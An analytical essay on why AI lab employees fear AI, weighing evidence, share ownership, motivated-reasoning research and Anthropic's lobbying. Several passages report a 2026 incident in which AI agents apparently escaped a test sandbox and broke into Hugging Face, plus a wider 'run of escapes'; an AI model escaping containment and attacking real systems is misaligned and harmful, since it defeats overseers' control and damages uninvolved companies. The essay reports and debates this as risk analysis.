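One survey result counts against the idea that closeness to AI produces fear. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But "firms" here includes companies of every kind, and the survey took place two years before the Hugging Face incident.

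Even if the people who build AI are less certain than others, they are not necessarily more afraid, because it depends on what they are uncertain about. An engineer who doubts that a model is safe has a reason to worry more than a salesman who trusts the safety tests, but an engineer who doubts that current methods will ever lead to superintelligence has a reason to be calmer than an investor who is sure they will. Uncertainty also tends to pull estimates away from both 0% and 100%, which could explain Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10%.

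### Does the fear rise after events?

If staff are responding to evidence, they should express more fear after alarming events, and in 2026 they did. The July open letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) links the concern of September to the same incident. Aidan Clark first publicly expressed doubts about the pace that month, and Christiano cited new mathematical results by AI systems when he gave his estimate in November.

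But some of the increase followed what other people had said. Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke up soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which gave them no new information about the models but did give them an occasion to say publicly what they already thought. We also probably hear more about increases in fear than decreases, because an employee who becomes less worried after a good test result has little reason to post about it.

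The fear is also much older than this evidence. Sam Altman was already giving warnings in 2015, and NPR first visited the research institute MIRI in 2011. Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, says the worry comes from "a pretty straightforward logical problem": if people build something smarter than themselves, how do they keep it on their side? People can ask that question without seeing an unreleased model. What staff have seen explains well why many of them became more worried in 2026, but it doesn't explain well why the first of them started worrying.

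### People who know as much and are less afraid

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that underlies modern AI. Hinton has warned that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for about a decade and could see its models before the public did, thinks people overstate such dangers. Field's survey suggested that some sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments about AI safety, but LeCun has debated those arguments for years.

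In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to identify where people like these differ. They analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many leading AI researchers. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. A third, GPT-4.1, combined their work. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions.

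The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 82% of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements in these contradictory pairs, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises used | Share of root disagreements |
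|---|---|---|
| Causes: how one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Guests talk about current facts more than anything else, but they disagree about them only half as often as they would if every kind of premise were equally open to dispute. Two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. Differences in values matter less, at least on this subject. They seem to matter more when guests discuss AI companions and what counts as a real relationship, though that sample is small.

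The paper compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and people to develop countermeasures as it does, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. He thinks that if someone uses AI to manipulate people, the targets' own AI assistants will block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects new techniques to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead.

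Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. He says that to guarantee it, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keep it bug-free for a century or more while it rewrote itself. He adds that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that nobody recovers from.

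Early access to models could help settle only some of this. A researcher who has watched progress double in speed has a reason to doubt that it will stay gradual, but seeing an unreleased model can't tell them whether humanity would get a second chance. Marius Hobbhahn and Heidy Khlaaf also drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face incident, though neither disputed what the models had done. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect of much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, who has audited nuclear plants and once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, replied in effect that OpenAI had built a poor container. She said sandboxes, the software enclosures that labs use for such tests, are "notoriously insecure", whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical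 systems from the internet.

The study by Koçak and colleagues would miss any disagreement that came from secret evidence, because guests cannot discuss confidential results on a podcast. It also analysed what people said in public, which may differ from their private reasons. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. The main finding has outside support from an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months and also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes. Few of those experts changed their minds.

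Chinese companies would offer another useful comparison, because their staff also build very capable models, but in a different culture and under different laws. If they were just as afraid, the evidence would be a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to San Francisco. But almost nothing is known about what they think. Of the respondents who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, about 8%, or roughly 300 people, were in China. All answered in English, and the paper does not report their worries separately. In its article on the September pause, 北京商报 wrote that the run of escapes had amplified public concern in the technology world, but the people it cited, Bill Gates, Dario Amodei and Altman, were all Americans. Staff at Chinese labs may be calmer, or they may be less free to speak, so we cannot count China as a place where the builders of AI are unafraid.

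### When the cause of a belief counts against it

In a 2025 interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei complained that everyone assumes both optimists and doomers are exaggerating, and that nobody asks "what if they're right?" *Behind the Curtain* had counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. His question is fair because most explanations of the fear concern things like money or social standing, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

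The origin of a belief can matter, although philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of its origin. If a person would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is not evidence for it. We should then ignore their testimony and rely on whatever other evidence we have. A cause unconnected with a belief's truth therefore weakens the belief only if nothing else supports it.

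Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then learn that a lab researcher is afraid of one. If researchers are three times as likely to be afraid when the danger is real as when it is not, your estimate should rise to about 14%. If you then discover that this researcher would have been afraid whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should return to 5% and not fall to zero, because the researcher's fear is not evidence either way.

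A convenient belief can also be correct. Optimists and doomers share the belief that AI is immensely powerful, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) called "Probably true!" and, in the next sentence, a self-serving view that puts their work at the centre of the universe. Likewise, a researcher who is calm about AI and whose career depends on rapid progress may have a motive to find the risks small, but that motive is not evidence that the risks are large.

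An example that favours the sceptic is an engineer who feels that superintelligence must be close because the models have sped up the engineer's own work so much. VandeHei and Allen describe lab employees who watch AI all day and then spend their nights and weekends discussing it with fellow obsessives. Someone who lived like that might well feel that something enormous was near even if progress was about to stall. Such impressions are also unreliable about the present. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey of its own staff about how they used its models, and found that the results were of little use for judging the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If the engineer's feeling is all we have, we should give it very little weight. METR's measurements in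 November did provide some independent support for the belief that research had become faster, but not for the belief that superintelligence is close.

The Hugging Face incident supports those who are worried, even if everyone at OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate how dangerous its models are. Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to the police and announced it five days before OpenAI said whose models were responsible, and METR has since investigated the agents' behaviour independently. This is good evidence that AI agents can escape from a test and attack a real company. It is not enough to show that such agents could end human civilisation within ten years, because one would also expect such an incident from fairly capable models in a badly built container.

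## Is the fear a way to sell the product or shape the rules?

Many outsiders are more cynical, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers and investors that it is powerful. Fortune (2026) writes that sceptics have seen the labs' warnings as part of a push to make their products "seem all-powerful". Jacob Coxon denied that his own warning was a stunt.

People who make this accusation may mean that the speakers don't believe their own warnings. They may mean that the speakers do believe them, but that companies repeat the warnings because doing so is profitable. Or they may mean only that the warnings help the companies, whatever anyone intends. Proof that an executive is really afraid would refute only the first of these claims.

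### Who accuses the companies of what

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar". In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, for example to shut out competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

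Sacks's words leave open whether Clark believes what he says, since a strategy can use a real fear. Sacks's next challenge was more clearly about sincerity. After the heads of the labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. His question implies that people who truly feared their own models would stop.

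Even some hostile critics accept that part of the fear is real. The blog post *Selling You The End Of The World* attributes the warnings to engineers who read a lot of science fiction and got spooked by their own "algorithmic card tricks", and to executives who want to exaggerate what their software can do and scare lawmakers into passing rules that suit them.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain and now teaches AI online, gave a longer list of motives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. In his account, fear can lead governments to burden competitors, especially those who give their models away. It can also interest investors and attract cheap publicity. It lets companies and politicians present themselves as saviours, and it creates customers for businesses that help others comply with new rules.

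Ng then describes a process in which nobody has to lie. Someone says something mild about the dangers of AI and gets attention or praise for it, so next time they say something stronger. After a few rounds, they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. This is a better argument than the list because it explains how rewards could produce a sincere alarmist. Ng also admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about whether a policy is good. He discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

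The science writer Philip Ball also thinks the fear is now sincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this account, the fear began as self-promotion. The timing counts against this, because some of these people were afraid before they had anything to promote.

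Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes the argument that depends least on motives. In a 2021 essay he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that inflates the thing it criticises. He had in mind critics of social media who accepted the companies' boasts that they could steer people's behaviour, and presented that power as a menace. Such critics advertise the company's product even if they are sincere and detest the company.

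Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, apply similar reasoning to AI. They told KQED that AI's boosters and doomers are flip sides of the same coin. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' alarms were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Critics in the same article said the alarms distract people from harm the companies are already doing.

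Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), makes a milder version of this point in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, arguing that people who blindly believe the warnings about extinction will miss real risks such as economic and social upheaval. Vinsel might object to this argument too, since it also assumes that AI will transform how people live.

Criti-hype is a useful idea, but it cannot show that a warning is false. If AI really were powerful enough to be dangerous, every accurate warning about it would also advertise its power, just as anyone who warns that a new explosive is unstable also tells people that it explodes.

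### How a warning could pay

Ng mocks the investor's reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Some of what the labs publish does work as both a warning and a sales pitch. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that it proved AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". This gives lawmakers a reason to regulate, but an investor could easily take it as a reason to buy Anthropic's shares. In the same essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI needs better marketing and said that people worry because the risks are real.

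However, danger raises a company's value only if investors expect it to stay in control of the product and keep the profits. A model that breaks into other companies' systems is a legal liability, and a government might ban it. Investors in a chemical company do not pay more when they learn that its factory might explode. The best pitch would be that the product is immensely powerful and under the company's control. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence weakens that pitch.

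A company can also profit from being the careful one. Zalmanson points out in *The Double Language of the AI Race* that tobacco companies denied the harm their products did, whereas AI companies dramatise the dangers of theirs. Their message, he writes, is that such a dangerous technology must stay in the right hands, which "always seem to be our own".

By Amodei's own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win staff from its rivals. When candidates accept a job there because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for the company in the lead. He thinks it is good because the rivals copy the practice. This is fairly strong evidence that caution benefits the company, but not that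 the caution is fake, because a company could want both the recruits and the safety.

Sacks repeated the argument about costs after Amodei published that essay on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the essay's proposals "regulatory capture" and said they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". For example, if the law required a $10 million audit (the numbers here are invented), a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of them on it, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend half.

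Whether this happens depends on who has to comply. Anthropic praised SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law, for exempting start-ups and smaller companies, and the testing Amodei proposed in June would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. With exemptions like these, the costs would be hardest on companies just above the threshold, which can afford to train a very capable model but have much less money than OpenAI. Sacks's objection would be stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold, and some safety advocates do worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

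A rule can also help the leading companies by requiring only what they already do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A growing competitor would have to build the same procedures from scratch once it became large enough for the law to cover it.

Sacks has interests too. Gizmodo notes that he is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Those interests don't refute his argument, and the same is true of Amodei's position.

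### What Anthropic has asked lawmakers for

Lobbying is a better test than essays about fear, because the text of a bill shows which rules a company is willing to accept. Anthropic's requests changed considerably between June and November 2026.

In June, Amodei proposed regulating advanced AI models like aircraft. A government agency, or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government, would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* calls the timing deliberate, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

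On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was weaker than Amodei's essay in at least two ways.

The first weakness concerned the evaluators. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they would have to register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and that no agency could set standards for them. The labs could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the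 lowest price.

The draft also made it hard to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

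These conditions are a poor fit for the fear of extinction. Paul Christiano describes a danger that could build up over many improvements, with no single release that a court could recognise as an imminent disaster. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling escapes and automated research.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic had helped to pass all three. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, which would override much the same laws but also require evaluators to be licensed. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

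The draft is good evidence that Anthropic protects its own interests, but poor evidence for what Sacks alleges. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would ask for expensive audits, and this draft would have allowed cheap ones. It would also have removed some of the state rules that Sacks complained about. Hashim argues that a "capricious" administration had targeted Anthropic, which then tried to limit what the government could do to it. Someone could sincerely fear both AI and the government and still write a bill that protects better against the government.

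The November essay proposes much more, outlining a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the labs. The government could block a model's training as well as its release. After building a new model, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

That delay could slow Anthropic's research. METR credited most of the recent speed-up in the company's progress to help from AI. If a lab built a much better model every six months, its researchers would have to work without the latest one for between a third and a half of the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the rule internally, and VandeHei and Allen say the company delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. This partly answers Sacks's challenge, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for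 a law. But 14 days is at most a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants every company to accept, and he says only a law can ensure that they all comply.

A sceptic could reply that competitors often benefit from a limit that applies to all of them. Developing AI is expensive, and companies that agreed to slow down together could save money without falling behind one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. Companies with a common interest might behave this way, but so might frightened competitors if none of them dared to slow down much alone. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he is not asking for anything that would put Anthropic out of business.

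Asking for a law carries little risk if it has no chance of passing. By late November, Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, and their leaders had joined the calls for AI legislation, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei was therefore more likely to get what he asked for than he would have been a year earlier.

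### Reasons to believe them

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he thinks the fear is sincere. He has spent his adult life on the fringes of the AI safety community, and he writes that its members have explained what they believe, and why, for about two decades. By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had published the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. There was no such product to sell then, and the idea sounded like science fiction. Goedecke is not defending his own belief, since he finds the danger too silly to believe.

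The fear helped to create DeepMind, so that company, at least, cannot have invented it. According to the magazine Arc, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg first took the prospect of superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak.

Goedecke's argument proves less about today's executives. He says in a footnote that he uses "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" as rough synonyms, but most employees of a frontier lab are not all three. Yudkowsky's sincerity in 2008 does not show that a vice-president who joined from another software company in 2025 is sincere. Companies can also make an old belief prominent for new reasons, by promoting the people who hold it or publicising it when it suits them.

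What staff say in private is more direct evidence. If the warnings were publicity, staff should sound calmer when no customers are listening. Coxon said his senior colleagues sounded more worried in private, and Jasmine Sun heard serious worries off the record. VandeHei and Allen report that in November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting. A company might leak such stories on purpose, but saying that its own employees want to halt its main business would be an odd way to promote it.

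Some people's warnings have cost them money. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to go public (Fortune, 2026). This is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether colleagues who kept their shares are sincere. Owning shares may influence even sincere beliefs.

The warnings have also lost the companies some goodwill in Washington. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) wrote in October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the builders' fears in support of a ban on superintelligence. This suggests that warnings don't always help the companies, since Sanders accepted their picture of AI's power and concluded that they should not be allowed to build it.

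### What each accusation predicts

| Accusation | What we should expect if it is true | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The speakers don't believe the warnings | The warnings begin once there is a product to sell | No |
| The speakers don't believe the warnings | Staff sound calmer in private | No, judging by the few accounts available |
| The speakers don't believe the warnings | Nobody gives anything up because of them | No: Coxon lost his shares and Anthropic delayed a training run |
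| Companies repeat sincere warnings because they pay | Some warnings also praise the product | Yes, as with Mythos |
| Companies repeat sincere warnings because they pay | A company asks for weaker rules when they would bind it | Yes in October, much less so in November |
| Companies repeat sincere warnings because they pay | The warnings fade when they become costly | Not so far: they grew louder after Washington complained |
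| The warnings help the companies regardless | Opponents also spread the idea that AI is immensely powerful | Yes, as with Sanders |
| The warnings help the companies regardless | New rules favour the leading labs | Unclear: Congress had passed no new law by early December |

Lying is the weakest general explanation for the warnings, though it could be true of particular executives. The idea that companies repeat sincere warnings because the warnings help their business is stronger, but harder to refute. A critic can say that Anthropic is protecting its profits if it asks for weak rules, and its reputation or its lead if it asks for strict ones. For the accusation to be worth much, critics have to name in advance something that a self-interested company would refuse to do.

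The FRONTIER Act could provide such a test in 2027. Licensed evaluators would reduce Anthropic's control over its own audits, and the company left them out when it wrote its own bill. If it lobbied for them while they had a real chance of becoming law, that would be hard to explain as marketing. If it praised strict rules in essays but worked in private meetings to have them removed, Sacks would still be wrong about small rivals, but people who suspect the company's motives would have a much stronger case.

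## How does owning company shares affect what they believe?

Lab staff receive much of their pay as shares or options to buy them. People whose savings depend on one company will hope it does well, and that hope can influence what they believe about AI. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people cannot believe something merely because they want it to be true. They try to be rational, and accept the conclusion only if they find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, but their search for that justification is biased. For example, students who want to believe that they will do well may remember their past successes more readily than their failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality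 suits them to academic work. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't realise that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion. When the opposing arguments are strong enough, people often accept a conclusion they dislike.

On this account, what people want to be true affects their beliefs most when there is little evidence. An engineer cannot easily believe that a model passed a test it failed. But there is no such test for whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the same engineer could find respectable arguments for any probability from tiny to large.

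### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

One of the clearest demonstrations is a bargaining experiment in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), in which 98 business students worked in pairs to settle a lawsuit. One student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had decided on an award after reading the same pages. Before bargaining, each student guessed the award and could earn money or course credit for a close guess.

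The pairs then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The result counted towards the students' grades.

In 26 pairs of students, the plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than the defendants, although both had read the same evidence and the plaintiffs gained nothing by guessing too high. Nine of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers first asked both students to write down the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in those pairs was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle.

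In earlier research, the team had only told people about the bias, and this made no difference. People who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively.

Course credit is a much smaller prize than a fortune in shares, and students in a classroom may behave differently from professionals. However, the researchers also found signs of the bias among professional negotiators. They asked representatives of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable to their own, since each side uses such comparisons to argue about pay. The answers showed a self-serving bias, which was related to failures to reach agreement. This evidence is weaker because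 it does not come from an experiment. As Autor (2006) points out in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the negotiators may have answered strategically, or a third factor may explain both their answers and the disputes.

These studies show that being on one side of a dispute biases judgment, but the plaintiffs in the bargaining experiment had both a side and a reward, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the reward. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a case of cheating for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgments still favoured the side they had been working for. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found self-serving judgments in both lawyers and law students when they represent a client. A lab employee might therefore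 lean towards the company's view of AI even without owning any shares.

### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

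Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the opening price, each stake was worth about $27 billion. The co-founders include Dario Amodei; Jack Clark, who has written about his own fear of AI; and Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on what happens inside its models. They have promised to give most of this wealth away. If each gives away 80% of their equity, the figure Fortune reported, each would still have more than $5 billion at the opening price.

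It is harder to find out what ordinary employees own. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), an essay by a philosopher about to join the company, a commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Carlsmith says that equity makes up a large fraction of total pay. According to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

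OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares in June 2026 but has not announced a date, according to 李, in *IPO前再套现*. Its staff have already been able to sell stock. About 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, and about 75 of these sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). The others received an average of $8.3 million. In August 2026 the company bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

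Anthropic's staff sold less in an earlier round in 2026 than the $5–6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for the listing. They may still have been afraid of AI. If everyone dies, cash is as worthless as shares, so fear of extinction gives a person no particular reason to sell, except to spend the money sooner. But the staff who kept their shares probably didn't expect governments to halt AI development soon, because expecting a halt would have given them a good reason to sell.

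### Which fears suit a shareholder

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee's shares will be worth $1 million if AI proves to be an ordinary technology, $10 million if it proves powerful and manageable, and nothing if governments halt its development. She thinks these outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, so the expected value of her shares is $6.3 million.

Now suppose a sceptic almost persuades her that AI is mostly hype. She raises the probability of the ordinary outcome to 80% and lowers that of the powerful one to 10%, and her expected wealth falls to $1.8 million. If a campaigner instead persuades her that there is a 40% chance of a halt and only a 30% chance of the powerful outcome, it falls to $3.3 million. She therefore has a financial motive to resist both and to believe that AI will be enormously powerful and that people will manage it.

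She can hold that belief and still be somewhat afraid. A technology valuable enough to make her rich could also do great damage, and she can admit this without giving up the $10 million as long as she thinks careful people, perhaps her colleagues, can handle the danger. Her equity therefore gives her a reason to look for flaws in any argument that AI is too dangerous to keep building, but no reason to deny that it is dangerous.

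The example leaves out extinction, which would make her shares worthless. But extinction would be equally bad for people who own no shares, and almost everyone would prefer not to believe in it, so owning shares probably adds little to that preference. Owning shares matters more when she considers what to do about the danger, since a halt would cost her money that most other people would not lose.

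An employee who owns shares cannot move their price with her opinion, so she gains nothing by deceiving herself. But on Kunda's account, merely wanting a conclusion is enough to bias her search for reasons. An executive, unlike her, can act on a conclusion. If Amodei decided that Anthropic ought to stop, he would have to choose between his judgment and many billions of dollars, most of which he has promised to charity.

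Much of what the labs' leaders say fits the comfortable belief. Amodei rejects a complete pause, and the July open letter did not call for one. Anthropic's share price rose from the equivalent of $58.90 at its last private fundraising, in May and June, to $111.50 in the first trades in November. Staff warned more loudly than ever during those months that AI might kill everyone, so warnings of that kind evidently did not cost shareholders much.

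Anthropic's prospectus connects the shares to the danger more directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. This is the feedback loop that Paul Christiano warned about. A researcher who decided the loop was too dangerous to start would also be deciding against the plan that supports the share price. Mowshowitz adds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

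None of this proves that owning shares produced the opinions. Someone with no shares might oppose a halt by one company because its competitors would carry on, or a halt by all of them because AI could cure diseases, and would then sign the same letters as the invented employee.

### When the fear comes before the shares

In the example, the employee owns shares first and adjusts her beliefs afterwards. But Jasmine Sun, the writer who interviewed lab researchers off the record, found young people in Silicon Valley who wanted shares because they were already afraid.

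The "permanent underclass" is a local joke about people who will own no share of AI when their labour loses its value. Sun told 80,000 Hours that she began to take it seriously after many conversations with young workers who had decided to apply to an AI lab instead of for other jobs specifically because they were worried about being trapped in that class. She says the AI community itself spreads the idea that people without "literal equity in frontier AI" will have no economic leverage, and that their children will suffer too.

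The reasoning makes some financial sense. If AI does most of the work, wages may fall while the profits of AI companies rise. Shares in a lab would then pay most when their owner could no longer earn a living, which makes them a kind of insurance. Since November anybody with savings has been able to buy shares in Anthropic, but labs give their employees shares as pay. Sun objects that most people in the world cannot protect themselves by "getting a job at OpenAI".

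People who expect AI to transform the economy may be more likely to seek out shares in AI companies. If so, shareholders will believe in powerful AI more than other people do, even if owning shares has never changed anyone's mind. A researcher who found this pattern could easily mistake the belief for a result of owning shares.

The same fear also draws people out of independent work. A friend of Sun's who was doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley told her that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to join labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would make them more employable there. Sun has watched independent writers and policy advocates join labs too. The Berkeley figure is one student's estimate, and people have always left universities for better pay. But Sun thinks the number of people moving to a few labs has a lot to do with the belief that everyone needs a stake.

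She doubts that anyone can do credible journalism or policy advocacy while working for a lab, because other people will correctly see them as doing its marketing and lobbying. Each outsider who joins a lab leaves one fewer knowledgeable person who can judge the labs with no money at stake. If employees' shares make outsiders trust the labs' warnings less, and those warnings also persuade more outsiders to join the labs, the public will have fewer people to turn to for a second opinion.

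### What insiders say about their own bias

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable grantmaker, much of it writing about the dangers of AI. He left in 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In his essay about the move, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic were building had a double-digit probability of destroying "the entire future of the human species". He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try yet, but he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

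Carlsmith recognised that owning shares could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. As a precaution, he kept his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave, or cope if the shares lost their value. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

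Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he would not casually turn down so much money. He mentioned what he could donate, his freedom and security, help for his family and perhaps having children. His best guess was that he should accept the shares "for now" and keep thinking about it. He also warned that a shareholder whose beliefs are unbiased can see what would be best for the world and still prefer what is best for shareholders.

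Another Anthropic employee, who also owned shares, was much less worried. They said they often argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and could not remember ever thinking about their equity while doing so. When a reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim, then listed sources of bias they thought were much stronger, including their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

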